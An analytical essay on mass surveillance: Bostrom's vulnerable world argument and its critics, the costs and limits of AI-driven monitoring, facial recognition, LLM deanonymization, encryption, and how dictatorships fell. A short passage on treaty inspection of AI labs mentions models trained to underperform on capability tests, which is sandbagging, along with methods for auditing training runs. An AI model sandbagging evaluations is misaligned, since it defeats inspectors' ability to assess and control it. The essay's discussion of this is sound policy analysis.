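Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, doubt that giving individuals more rights over their data will solve the problem, because people don't read privacy notices, give their data away when asked, and often blame themselves when it harms them. They would rather the law limited what organisations may collect and do. An AI assistant that checked every decision for its owner might answer part of this objection, since the owner would no longer have to spot the problem. But the owner would still need a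 court or an official with the power to change the outcome.

Governments could also test their systems before anyone has to appeal. A Dutch state commission has designed a discrimination test for public bodies, and the country's anti-discrimination coordinator wanted to make it compulsory. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the interior minister has decided to keep it voluntary.

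## The case for world-wide surveillance as protection against catastrophe

The Dutch and Australian governments built their schemes to recover money. There would be a much stronger reason to watch everyone if a few people could otherwise destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom examines when a few people might have that power and what kind of surveillance could stop them from using it.

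### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't uninvent a technology, and he thinks we have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are hard and expensive to make, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government might close its physics departments, but scientists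 abroad would soon make the same discovery. After the first cities were destroyed, the police would confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers. This is Bostrom's optimistic scenario, and in his pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

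- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

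*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if they could and could not be deterred. He has no direct evidence for that figure, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Even if the true figure were one in a hundred million, about 80 people each bombing a city would still be a disaster, and just one of them could kill billions with a sufficiently deadly germ.

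### Why policing and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Governments could restrict technology, but stopping all invention would do so much harm that he counts it as a catastrophe itself. Slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up defences is more sensible and gains time, but it fails if no good defence exists.

Changing people's motives would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person, a hundred or ten thousand, and Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people shifts it by only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a tenfold range. That would cut the risk by about 10% if the possibilities span three ranges and by about 5% if they span six.

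That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing addresses weapons that individuals could make, while governance addresses dangers that states create, as when each of two nuclear powers could win by striking first, or when every country gains by polluting. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

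### The freedom tag

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would classify what the wearer was doing, including his hand movements. If something looked suspicious, a "freedom officer" would watch the video and could question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People could take the tag off only where other sensors covered them. The tag's cameras could capture whatever the wearer typed or read, so the police would not have to break anyone's encryption.

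Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have come to about $1.08 trillion, or roughly 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1% only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom does not break down the $140 or claim that anyone could have built the system for that price. He suggests the system could save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, if it worked as advertised.

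Surveillance would have to catch almost every plotter. If 8,000 people tried to release a germ that could kill billions, the police could miss no more than about one in 11,500 to have an even chance of stopping them all. False alarms would also be a problem. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But if one person in a million is a plotter, a system that is 99% accurate flags about 10,000 innocent people for each one. A second, equally accurate check with independent errors would reduce that to about 100.

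The tag has an advantage over software that scores people by their friends and opinions, because it records what they do. Someone assembling a bomb is unlikely to be innocent, but growing a dangerous virus may look much like growing a harmless one.

### A framework without a verdict

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how rulers might use such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and guarded. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, since the government could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live.

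He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he declines to say whether it outweighs the reasons against. This reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, so a state could not use it to justify using the tag to find tax cheats or critics.

A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a system of tags would take years to build. One answer is to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody meant to turn the key, but he argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. It might, but a panicked government could also remove the careful system's safeguards, which would take far less work than building a new system.

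### Fear as a road to tyranny

Bryan Caplan had warned about this kind of reasoning a decade earlier, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic. He imagined countries tiring of negotiating environmental treaties one at a time, signing a single treaty to cover everything, and pressuring countries that stay out. In his scenario, the agency that enforces the treaty ends up running much of each member's domestic policy and may grow into a political union.

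Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically but might not stay democratic, and by then no free country would be left outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could no longer escape bad policies by moving abroad.

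Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarian rule is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks moderation and inaction are underrated, because many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich while some that waged "total war" on it starved. Poverty is a poor comparison for a black ball, however, because a country can survive a bad poverty policy and try another.

He describes fear of catastrophe as a particularly scary path to world tyranny, but does not say it is the most likely one. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect of a lasting totalitarian world government, even though he put the chance of one at 5%.

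Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir, goes much further. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy takes power before the end of the world. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". He called Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science.

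The argument doesn't depend on the theology. Thiel had already applied it to Bostrom's paper in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024. Two early twentieth-century novels describe a charming world dictator without explaining convincingly how he took over. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provided the explanation. Nobody would want a world surveillance state for its own sake, but sufficiently frightened people might accept one. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, he says, such a state might have to monitor every keystroke everywhere, and it would have no rival to check its power.

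He adds that halting technology would be dangerous too, because people in a stagnant economy would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and turn to autocrats. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay that reconstructs his reasoning, concludes that people should accept more risk from new technology in return for growth.

Thiel misdescribes Bostrom, who rejects a general halt to science and discusses surveillance partly as a way to let research continue safely. Thiel also gives a weak reason for worrying more about a world state than about Armageddon, which is that hardly anyone worries about a world state. That may be a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

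Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. In a second essay on the subject, written with Sam Wolfe (2026), Thiel portrays this figure as a kindly administrator who builds shared rules for AI and climate. The argument could be right even though it suits him, but it fits awkwardly with his business, since a company like Palantir could supply the tools for the state he fears. He does object to some existing surveillance, particularly the tracking of money through banks and tax treaties.

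History gives his prediction only partial support. By 1946, campaigners were telling the public to choose "one world or none", and many atomic scientists wanted international control of nuclear energy. Yet eighty years of fear have not produced a world government, and states kept their bombs, which also suggests that Bostrom's remedy might not arrive in time. Fear has done more to expand surveillance by individual countries, as with the US Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001. It may therefore be more likely to produce many national surveillance states than a single global one.

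### Watching materials instead of people

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. A government can control nuclear weapons by watching plutonium and uranium rather than every physicist. The same method could work for any weapon that requires something scarce, traceable and hard to replace.

One way to guard against engineered diseases might be to control the supply of synthetic DNA. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. The companies could compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and check who the customer is. But a customer could split a sequence among several companies, or order from a country with lax rules, so the companies would have to share records and the rules would have to be international. The checks would also miss DNA made on machines that people already own.

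Inspectors could monitor development of the most advanced AI by watching large data centres. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip could do 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A banned run would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide from anyone who tracked chip sales and electricity use. But if better methods cut the calculations needed a hundredfold, about 290 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. A finished model is even harder to control, because a thief can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required.

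A treaty could limit what AI can do rather than how much computing it uses. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to test models inside the companies before release and check that no company was hiding a more capable one. If a company could train a model to do badly on the tests, inspectors would also need to see how the model was built. Even then, they would monitor a few companies and their staff, not the public.

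### Inspection that reveals only a breach

Companies and governments resist inspectors who might steal their secrets, but cryptography could reduce that problem. For example, a DNA company could turn each stretch of an order into a coded fingerprint and compare it with fingerprints of dangerous sequences. The comparison would reveal only whether the two matched, so the company would not see the list of dangerous sequences and the keepers of the list would not see the customer's design. Several institutions could each hold part of the key used to make the fingerprints, to prevent anyone from secretly testing guesses about what is on the list.

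A data centre could keep a sealed record of a training run in, say, 1,000 segments. An inspector would choose 60 at random, and a secure computer would repeat those calculations and report only whether the record was accurate. If the company had falsified 50 segments, the inspector would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. This method would not find undeclared data centres.

Bostrom calls this idea "structured transparency". Several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and each official receives only the information they need. In one version of the freedom tag, software would send an anonymized suspicious video to 100 random citizens, and the police would see it only if at least ten of them voted to investigate. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such designs, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve one.

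These designs protect secrets, but they do not limit which rules a government can enforce. A dictator could use the same cryptography to find out who attended a banned meeting and nothing else. Requiring several keyholders to approve each new rule would help only if the dictator could not appoint or threaten them all. A report that someone broke a rule could also be Kafkaesque if it came without evidence. A company that fails an inspection can open its records to prove its innocence, and a person accused because of a tag would similarly need the right to see the evidence and challenge it.

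### What would still require watching individuals

Narrow checks can cover a good deal for as long as dangerous projects need rare materials or large facilities:

| Danger | What inspectors could watch | When that would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | If enrichment became cheap and easy to hide |
| Engineered diseases | DNA orders, synthesis machines and certain laboratories | If people could easily make long stretches of DNA at home |
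| Training the most advanced AI | Chips and large data centres | If training needed far fewer chips |
| Misuse of a dangerous AI model | The companies that run it | Once people had copies on their own computers |
| A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Nothing scarce | From the start |

Only the last danger would call for watching nearly everyone from the start, and nobody has discovered such a weapon. Engineered diseases and copied AI models could come to resemble one. Governments can delay that by limiting who has DNA synthesis machines and protecting the most dangerous models from theft, which would be far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

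Even then, they could try something short of universal surveillance. Bostrom mentions barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment, or making only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. A list of one person in a thousand would contain eight million people, and would stop only the plotters on it. 80,000 Hours describes a similar dilemma with international bodies, which might need strong powers to prevent a catastrophe but which totalitarians could capture. It does not claim to know how to weigh one danger against the other.

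## Can machines watch and understand everyone at an affordable price?

Bostrom's $140 per person a year for monitoring everyone was a guess about the future. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology already exists and that whether a government uses it depends only on policy and budgets. Ball is a journalist who helped report Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). Over a decade ago, the NSA was collecting far more than it could analyse. When it tried to justify the cost to Congress, the only success it could cite was that its programme had helped catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

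Language models remove much of that backlog. But reading messages, transcribing speech, describing video and identifying faces have very different prices and error rates, so Ball could be right about only some of them.

### Gathering the raw material

Text is the easiest data to gather because companies already hold it. Chinese law requires internet companies to police what their users write. Ryan and colleagues describe a product from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, that checks workplace group chats, nicknames and internal announcements for banned content. A government that can order companies to do this hardly needs its own network for collecting text.

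Democracies also collect data in bulk. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. The group pieced this together from leaks, procurement requests and officials' public remarks. These sources are better evidence of what the agencies want from AI than of how well it works.

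Speech is harder to collect. In 2007, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that 396 university students they had recorded in the United States and Mexico spoke about 16,000 words a day on average. Much ordinary talk happens face to face, so telephone companies can't record it. A state that wanted all of it would need a microphone near everyone. Most people carry one in their phone, but a billion phones secretly recording all day would drain their batteries and send suspicious amounts of data. The state could more easily order everyone to install a listening app, but people would then know about it and could leave their phones in another room.

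Storage is no obstacle for text. At about six bytes a word, a year of one person's speech takes up 35 megabytes. For 1.4 billion people, roughly China's population, the total is 49 petabytes, which would fit on about 1,600 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Video takes far more space. China's 600 million cameras, recording at a modest one megabit per second each, would fill about 6.5 million such drives in a month.

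### The price of understanding it

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 21,000 tokens a day, or 7.7 million a year. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, having a model read everything one person said in a year would cost $0.77, and doing the same for 1.4 billion people would cost about $1.1 billion.

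The speech first has to be transcribed. At 150 words a minute, a day's 16,000 words take 107 minutes to say, or about 650 hours a year. The table assumes that transcription costs $0.04 per hour of audio, near the bottom of the commercial range in 2025. For video, it assumes that each image becomes 260 tokens, at the same price of $0.10 per million. These assumptions are rough, and a state with its own data centres would pay different prices.

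| Task | Cost per person a year | Cost for 1.4 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts with a cheap model | $0.77 | $1.1 billion |
| Reading them with a better model, at $2 per million tokens | $15 | $22 billion |
| Transcribing the speech | $26 | $36 billion |
| Describing one image every ten seconds from 600 million cameras | $35 | $49 billion |
| Describing one image every second from the same cameras | $350 | $490 billion |

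Adrian Zenz, a researcher who studies Chinese government budgets, put China's domestic security spending in 2017 at 1.24 trillion yuan, about $180 billion at that year's exchange rate. Reading with the cheap model would cost less than 1% of that sum. Transcription and reading together would cost about a fifth, and adding an image from every camera every ten seconds would bring the total to nearly half. An image every second would cost more than twice the whole budget. These figures exclude the cost of the microphones, the cameras and the officers who act on the results.

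A state could spend much less by using the better model only on text that the cheap one flags as odd. Sending 1% of the text to the better model would add about 15 cents per person. Transcription is simple enough that a government running its own software could probably do it for less than the commercial price.

Human listeners would cost far more than machines. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese companies most often offer their online censors between ¥3,000 and ¥6,000 a month, or $420 to $840. At $630 a month, a listener who worked eight hours every day could cover the speech of four or five people. China would need about 310 million listeners, costing $2.4 trillion a year, roughly sixty times the price of machine transcription and reading. This difference in cost is the strongest point in Ball's favour, because machines remove the old shortage of listeners.

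Computing capacity is a separate limit. Reading everything 1.4 billion people say would take about 0.9 quadrillion tokens a month. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products, so one company that size could already have done it. But processing an image from every camera every ten seconds would take 41 quadrillion tokens a month, over thirty times Google's total. Nobody could have bought that much at the 2025 price. In practice, a state would use small programs to detect movement or a particular face, and run a language model only when they found something. The state would then understand only the scenes that someone had thought to look for.

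### Why censors still hire people

Cheap surveillance is of little use if the model misunderstands what it reads. China's internet censorship is a good test because companies have to do so much of it and want to do it cheaply. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring and can delete banned material within seconds, but that the system still depends on human reviewers.

Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 advertisements from 2025 for reviewer jobs. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a sense of which stories were about to become sensitive. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, sells a system in which AI sorts the material and people handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context. Ryan and colleagues also cite the Open Technology Fund, which counted more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplying censorship staff in 2025.

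The advertisements don't show what share of decisions people make, or whether a better model could replace them. Reviewers earn so little that a company may keep them just to avoid being punished for a missed post. They also report new slang and the AI's mistakes to its engineers, and Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the need for reviewers.

The party often changes what it forbids. Older filters needed new training examples after each change. A language model can follow a written instruction the same day, but even with better models, an official will still have to notice the new joke or rumour and decide that it is dangerous.

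Models also understand some languages better than others. According to Ryan and colleagues, most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, cannot monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian or Korean effectively, because companies have little reason to build expensive models for such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models in these languages, with the stated aim of using them to monitor text, audio and video. Uyghurs and Tibetans are among the people it watches most closely, so models have been weakest in some of the languages it most wants to monitor.

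### Recognising a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results up to March 2026. NIST mostly uses good photographs of people facing the camera. Two British studies show how much accuracy falls when people are walking down a street.

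The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from five police operations in London in 2022. The 401 participants were actors, extras and police cadets who walked past the cameras among the ordinary crowd. The days were bright, and the organisers had asked participants not to look down at their phones. The laboratory ran the software on the recordings with a watchlist of 180,000 images, then scaled the results down to a list of 18,000, which is closer to the size police might use.

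University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex Police's live facial recognition system, also from Corsight, in 2025. They used 188 paid actors, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports the result.

| Test | People the system missed | False matches |
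|---|---|---|
| NIST: one police photograph against another | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million comparisons |
| NIST: a police photograph against 1.6 million others | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 300 searches |
| NIST: a kiosk picture against visa photographs | 1 in 30 | no comparable figure |
| National Physical Laboratory: London streets | 1 in 9 | 1 in 5,700 passers-by |
| Cambridge: Essex Police's live system | about 1 in 2 | extremely rare |

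The two street tests used the same alert threshold, so the threshold does not explain why one system found 89% of the people on its list and the other only 50.7%. Cameras, light and perhaps the software version may account for the gap. Within the London test, the share ranged from 84% on Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Essex Police paused its cameras after the Cambridge study, and its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that the supplier has since improved the software. The force decided to keep the same threshold after Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told it that a slightly lower one was not necessarily worthwhile. According to the National Physical Laboratory's analysis, the lower threshold would find 1.7% more wanted people but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%. If that means 0.23% of everyone who walks past, it would add 230 false alarms per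 100,000 faces.

Police forces prefer to publish their false alerts rather than their missed matches. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and only 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, but gives no figure for wanted people who walked past unnoticed. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. It may be that nobody on the watchlist passed by, but a count of alerts cannot show whether that happened or the cameras missed people.

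A state can make up for inaccurate cameras by using many of them. If each camera recognizes a wanted man half the time and the misses are independent, he has about a 3% chance of getting past five of them. The misses are not fully independent, because a hat or an old watchlist photograph can cause every camera on the street to miss him. Still, a regime hunting a few thousand known opponents already has a tool that will find many of them if they go out often.

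Naming everyone who walks past is much harder. The National Physical Laboratory notes that false alerts grow roughly in proportion to the size of the watchlist, as long as they are rare. A list a hundred times longer, with 1.8 million faces, would therefore produce a false alert for about one passer-by in 57. If the list included the whole population of China, almost everyone would look enough like somebody else on it to set off an alert at that threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more people.

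Phone records can reduce this problem by narrowing the list of possible matches. If they show which 1,800 people are near a junction, the software needs to compare a face with only those people's faces, and the laboratory estimates a false-alert rate of 1 in 57,000 for a list of that size. The method fails for anyone who left their phone at home, although a face that doesn't match the owner of any nearby phone gives the police a reason to look.

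Poor image quality remains a serious problem for facial recognition. In an experiment with artificial faces, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) found that the highest rate of missed matches was twenty times the highest rate of false matches. So blur mostly makes software fail to recognise people rather than confuse them with others. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) tried to repair poor images before matching them and concluded that models cannot yet handle real low-quality footage.

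When face recognition software finds no match, police can still ask it for the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, which can produce a false match. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in an American jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face. Among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, the false-match rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company says the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times in practice.

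People still identify most suspects in old footage. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images between April 2024 and March 2025, 2,126 of them with software, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). The man who obtained the figures founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces and wants more money for such staff. His figures don't show how many of the other images the software could have matched.

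### Linking an account to a person

People who write under a false name can still reveal personal details through what they write. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human work. The annotators could also be wrong, so the result is stronger evidence that a model can replace a human investigator than that either is right.

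Identifying an anonymous writer is harder, and until recently it took a skilled person hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had the agents search the web for the person behind each account. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

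In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They found 45.1% of the matches at a setting where 99% of the answers were right. An older method without language models found 0.1%.

These people were probably easier to identify than most, since they had never tried very hard to hide. Every profile also had a matching account, whereas a real search would include many people without one, some of whom would be falsely matched. Results were much weaker when the only clues were opinions about films. With 9,781 Reddit users and the same 99% standard, the system linked 2.8% across different film forums. At a looser 90% standard, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write rarely and share little that is personal still have some protection.

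Anthropic published interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details to keep the scientists anonymous. Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent try to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews, and they believe it named nine correctly. It gave names that were probably wrong for two others. In the remaining 22 cases it gave no answer or refused to try, though a government could use a model that does not refuse.

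At $1 to $4 each, one search for every person in China would cost between $1.4 billion and $5.6 billion, which is easily affordable. Even a list that was 99% right would need checking against other records.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell who is disloyal. People's writing contains clues to their city or profession, and researchers can check a model's guesses against the right answers. But someone who privately hates the government may have left no clues, and researchers have no reliable list of such people to test a model against.

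### Whether encryption still protects private messages

Apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Neither the company that carries the message nor a government that taps the network can read it. This encryption is the main technical obstacle to reading everyone's private messages, and in late 2026 AI cast doubt on part of it.

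On 30 November, Anthropic published one of its models' findings about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new encryption standards. Two days later, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that a second statement, from the NSA and two other US government bodies, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

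Rumours soon combined the two events into a claim that no encryption was safe. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption that is in everyday use.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography could be vulnerable. Many systems use these two older methods to agree on a secret key. Cloudflare had received a private briefing and would not give details. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already protects about 70% of internet traffic in Britain, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). Signal and the main browsers mostly use it too. Writing for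 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy call the news a big deal but tell ordinary users just to keep their software up to date (*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, 2026).

The lack of a public break is only moderately reassuring, since an intelligence agency that could read encrypted messages would have every reason to keep quiet. Old messages are a bigger worry, because a government can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until somebody finds a way to read it. Eurasia Review's *Who Could Read Your Messages In 2036?* gives the example of a nurse who sends a journalist proof that her hospital falsified its staffing records. If she used an older app, switching to a better one next year would not protect a copy that somebody had already made, and the people who eventually read it might work for a government that is not yet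 in power. The newer protections in Signal and iMessage also don't automatically cover old devices and backups.

Governments can often get around encryption without breaking it. They can seize or hack a phone, ban the app or send an informer into the group. Ball gives the hypothetical example of the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months building a believable history and then join the Signal groups where people plan protests. This would require little more than a chatbot that can keep up a conversation.

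Encryption therefore does little to protect someone the police have already singled out. It protects everyone else because the police have to break into phones or infiltrate groups one at a time to read their messages, which is expensive. AI agents that could find flaws in phones and manage thousands of informers would lower that cost, and could weaken this protection without breaking the encryption itself.

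### What money can and cannot buy

Ball is right about text that a company or government can already read. A rich state can afford to have machines read all of it, summarise it and link many pseudonyms to real people, while also searching for several thousand known faces at once. Poorer states could do much of this too, because the cost of reading grows with the population, at about a dollar per person.

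The main limits on recording and transcribing all speech, or describing everything that cameras capture, are money and computers. At 2025 prices, processing the speech would strain a large security budget, and processing continuous video would exceed it. Both should become affordable if the price of computing keeps falling.

More money alone would not make the machines reliable at recognising strangers in poor footage, understanding a joke that appeared yesterday, or working out what a silent person believes. But a state can make strangers easier to recognise by forcing everyone to stop and look into a camera at stations, shops and the doors of apartment blocks, which depends more on guards and obedient crowds than on better AI. Its pictures would then be closer to NIST's kiosk photographs, where the best software missed one person in 30, than to footage from the street in Essex, where the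 system missed half.

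## What ended past dictatorships, and would AI remove those causes?

A state that makes everyone stop and look into a camera needs guards to turn back anyone who refuses. Rulers have always depended on people to enforce their orders, and many fell when those people stopped helping. How much AI could prolong a regime therefore depends on what ended earlier regimes and whether machines could have replaced the people who abandoned them.

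### Who brings dictators down

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than a natural death or a regular procedure such as an election. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
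| A popular uprising removed them | 32 | 11% |
| They stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassins killed them | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power removed them | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces. Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is one of the 205 cases, and it left the Communist Party in power for another 27 years. A table of fallen rulers is therefore weak evidence of how regimes end.

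*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts regimes instead. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that decide who can lead, so Iran's change from a shah to a government of clerics in 1979 counts as the end of one autocracy and the start of another. Between 1946 and 2010, there were 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than a million people, and the median regime lasted 14 years. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

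Regimes run by a party tend to outlast those run by an army. Geddes (1999) put the average at almost 23 years for single-party regimes, 15 for personalist regimes (in which one man dominates both the army and the state) and 9 for military regimes. She explains the gap by what each group can expect after giving up power. Officers can usually return to the barracks with their careers intact, so a quarrelling junta often steps down. Party officials would lose their jobs, so during a leadership struggle they mostly avoid taking sides until they see who wins.

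Even monarchies, a durable type of regime, have failed at a rate of about 2% a year, which would give one of them a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting 500 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.14%, or about one-fourteenth of the monarchies' rate. AI could not reduce the risk that far by removing only one common cause of failure.

The causes have also changed over time. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, attributes almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s to military coups, but less than 10% of those in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War. (These shares are lower than Svolik's partly because the total includes exits through elections, term limits and deaths in office.) Democracy followed 45% of the exits through revolt but only 10% of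 those through a coup. If AI suppressed revolts but not coups, dictators would still lose power, but democracy would follow less often.

### East Germany in 1989

Few states have watched their people as closely as East Germany did. By 1988, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to BStU, the archive that kept the Stasi's files. In a country of some 16.4 million people, that was one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 87.

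The Stasi knew its opponents well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 dissident groups with some 2,500 members, 60 of whom it considered the hard core. Two men who led new opposition parties that autumn, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, were Stasi informants. In September its officers reported that even loyal party members were losing faith. But they could not say how many people who had been hiding their views would join a march. On 31 August the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, asked whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel told him it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent one.

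The protests in Leipzig took no secret planning because people gathered every Monday after prayers at St Nicholas Church. The police always knew when and where to find them. On 9 October, about 8,000 police, soldiers and members of factory militias were waiting in the city. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if they had to, and police had beaten demonstrators in Berlin that weekend. About 70,000 people marched, and the security forces did not fire on them.

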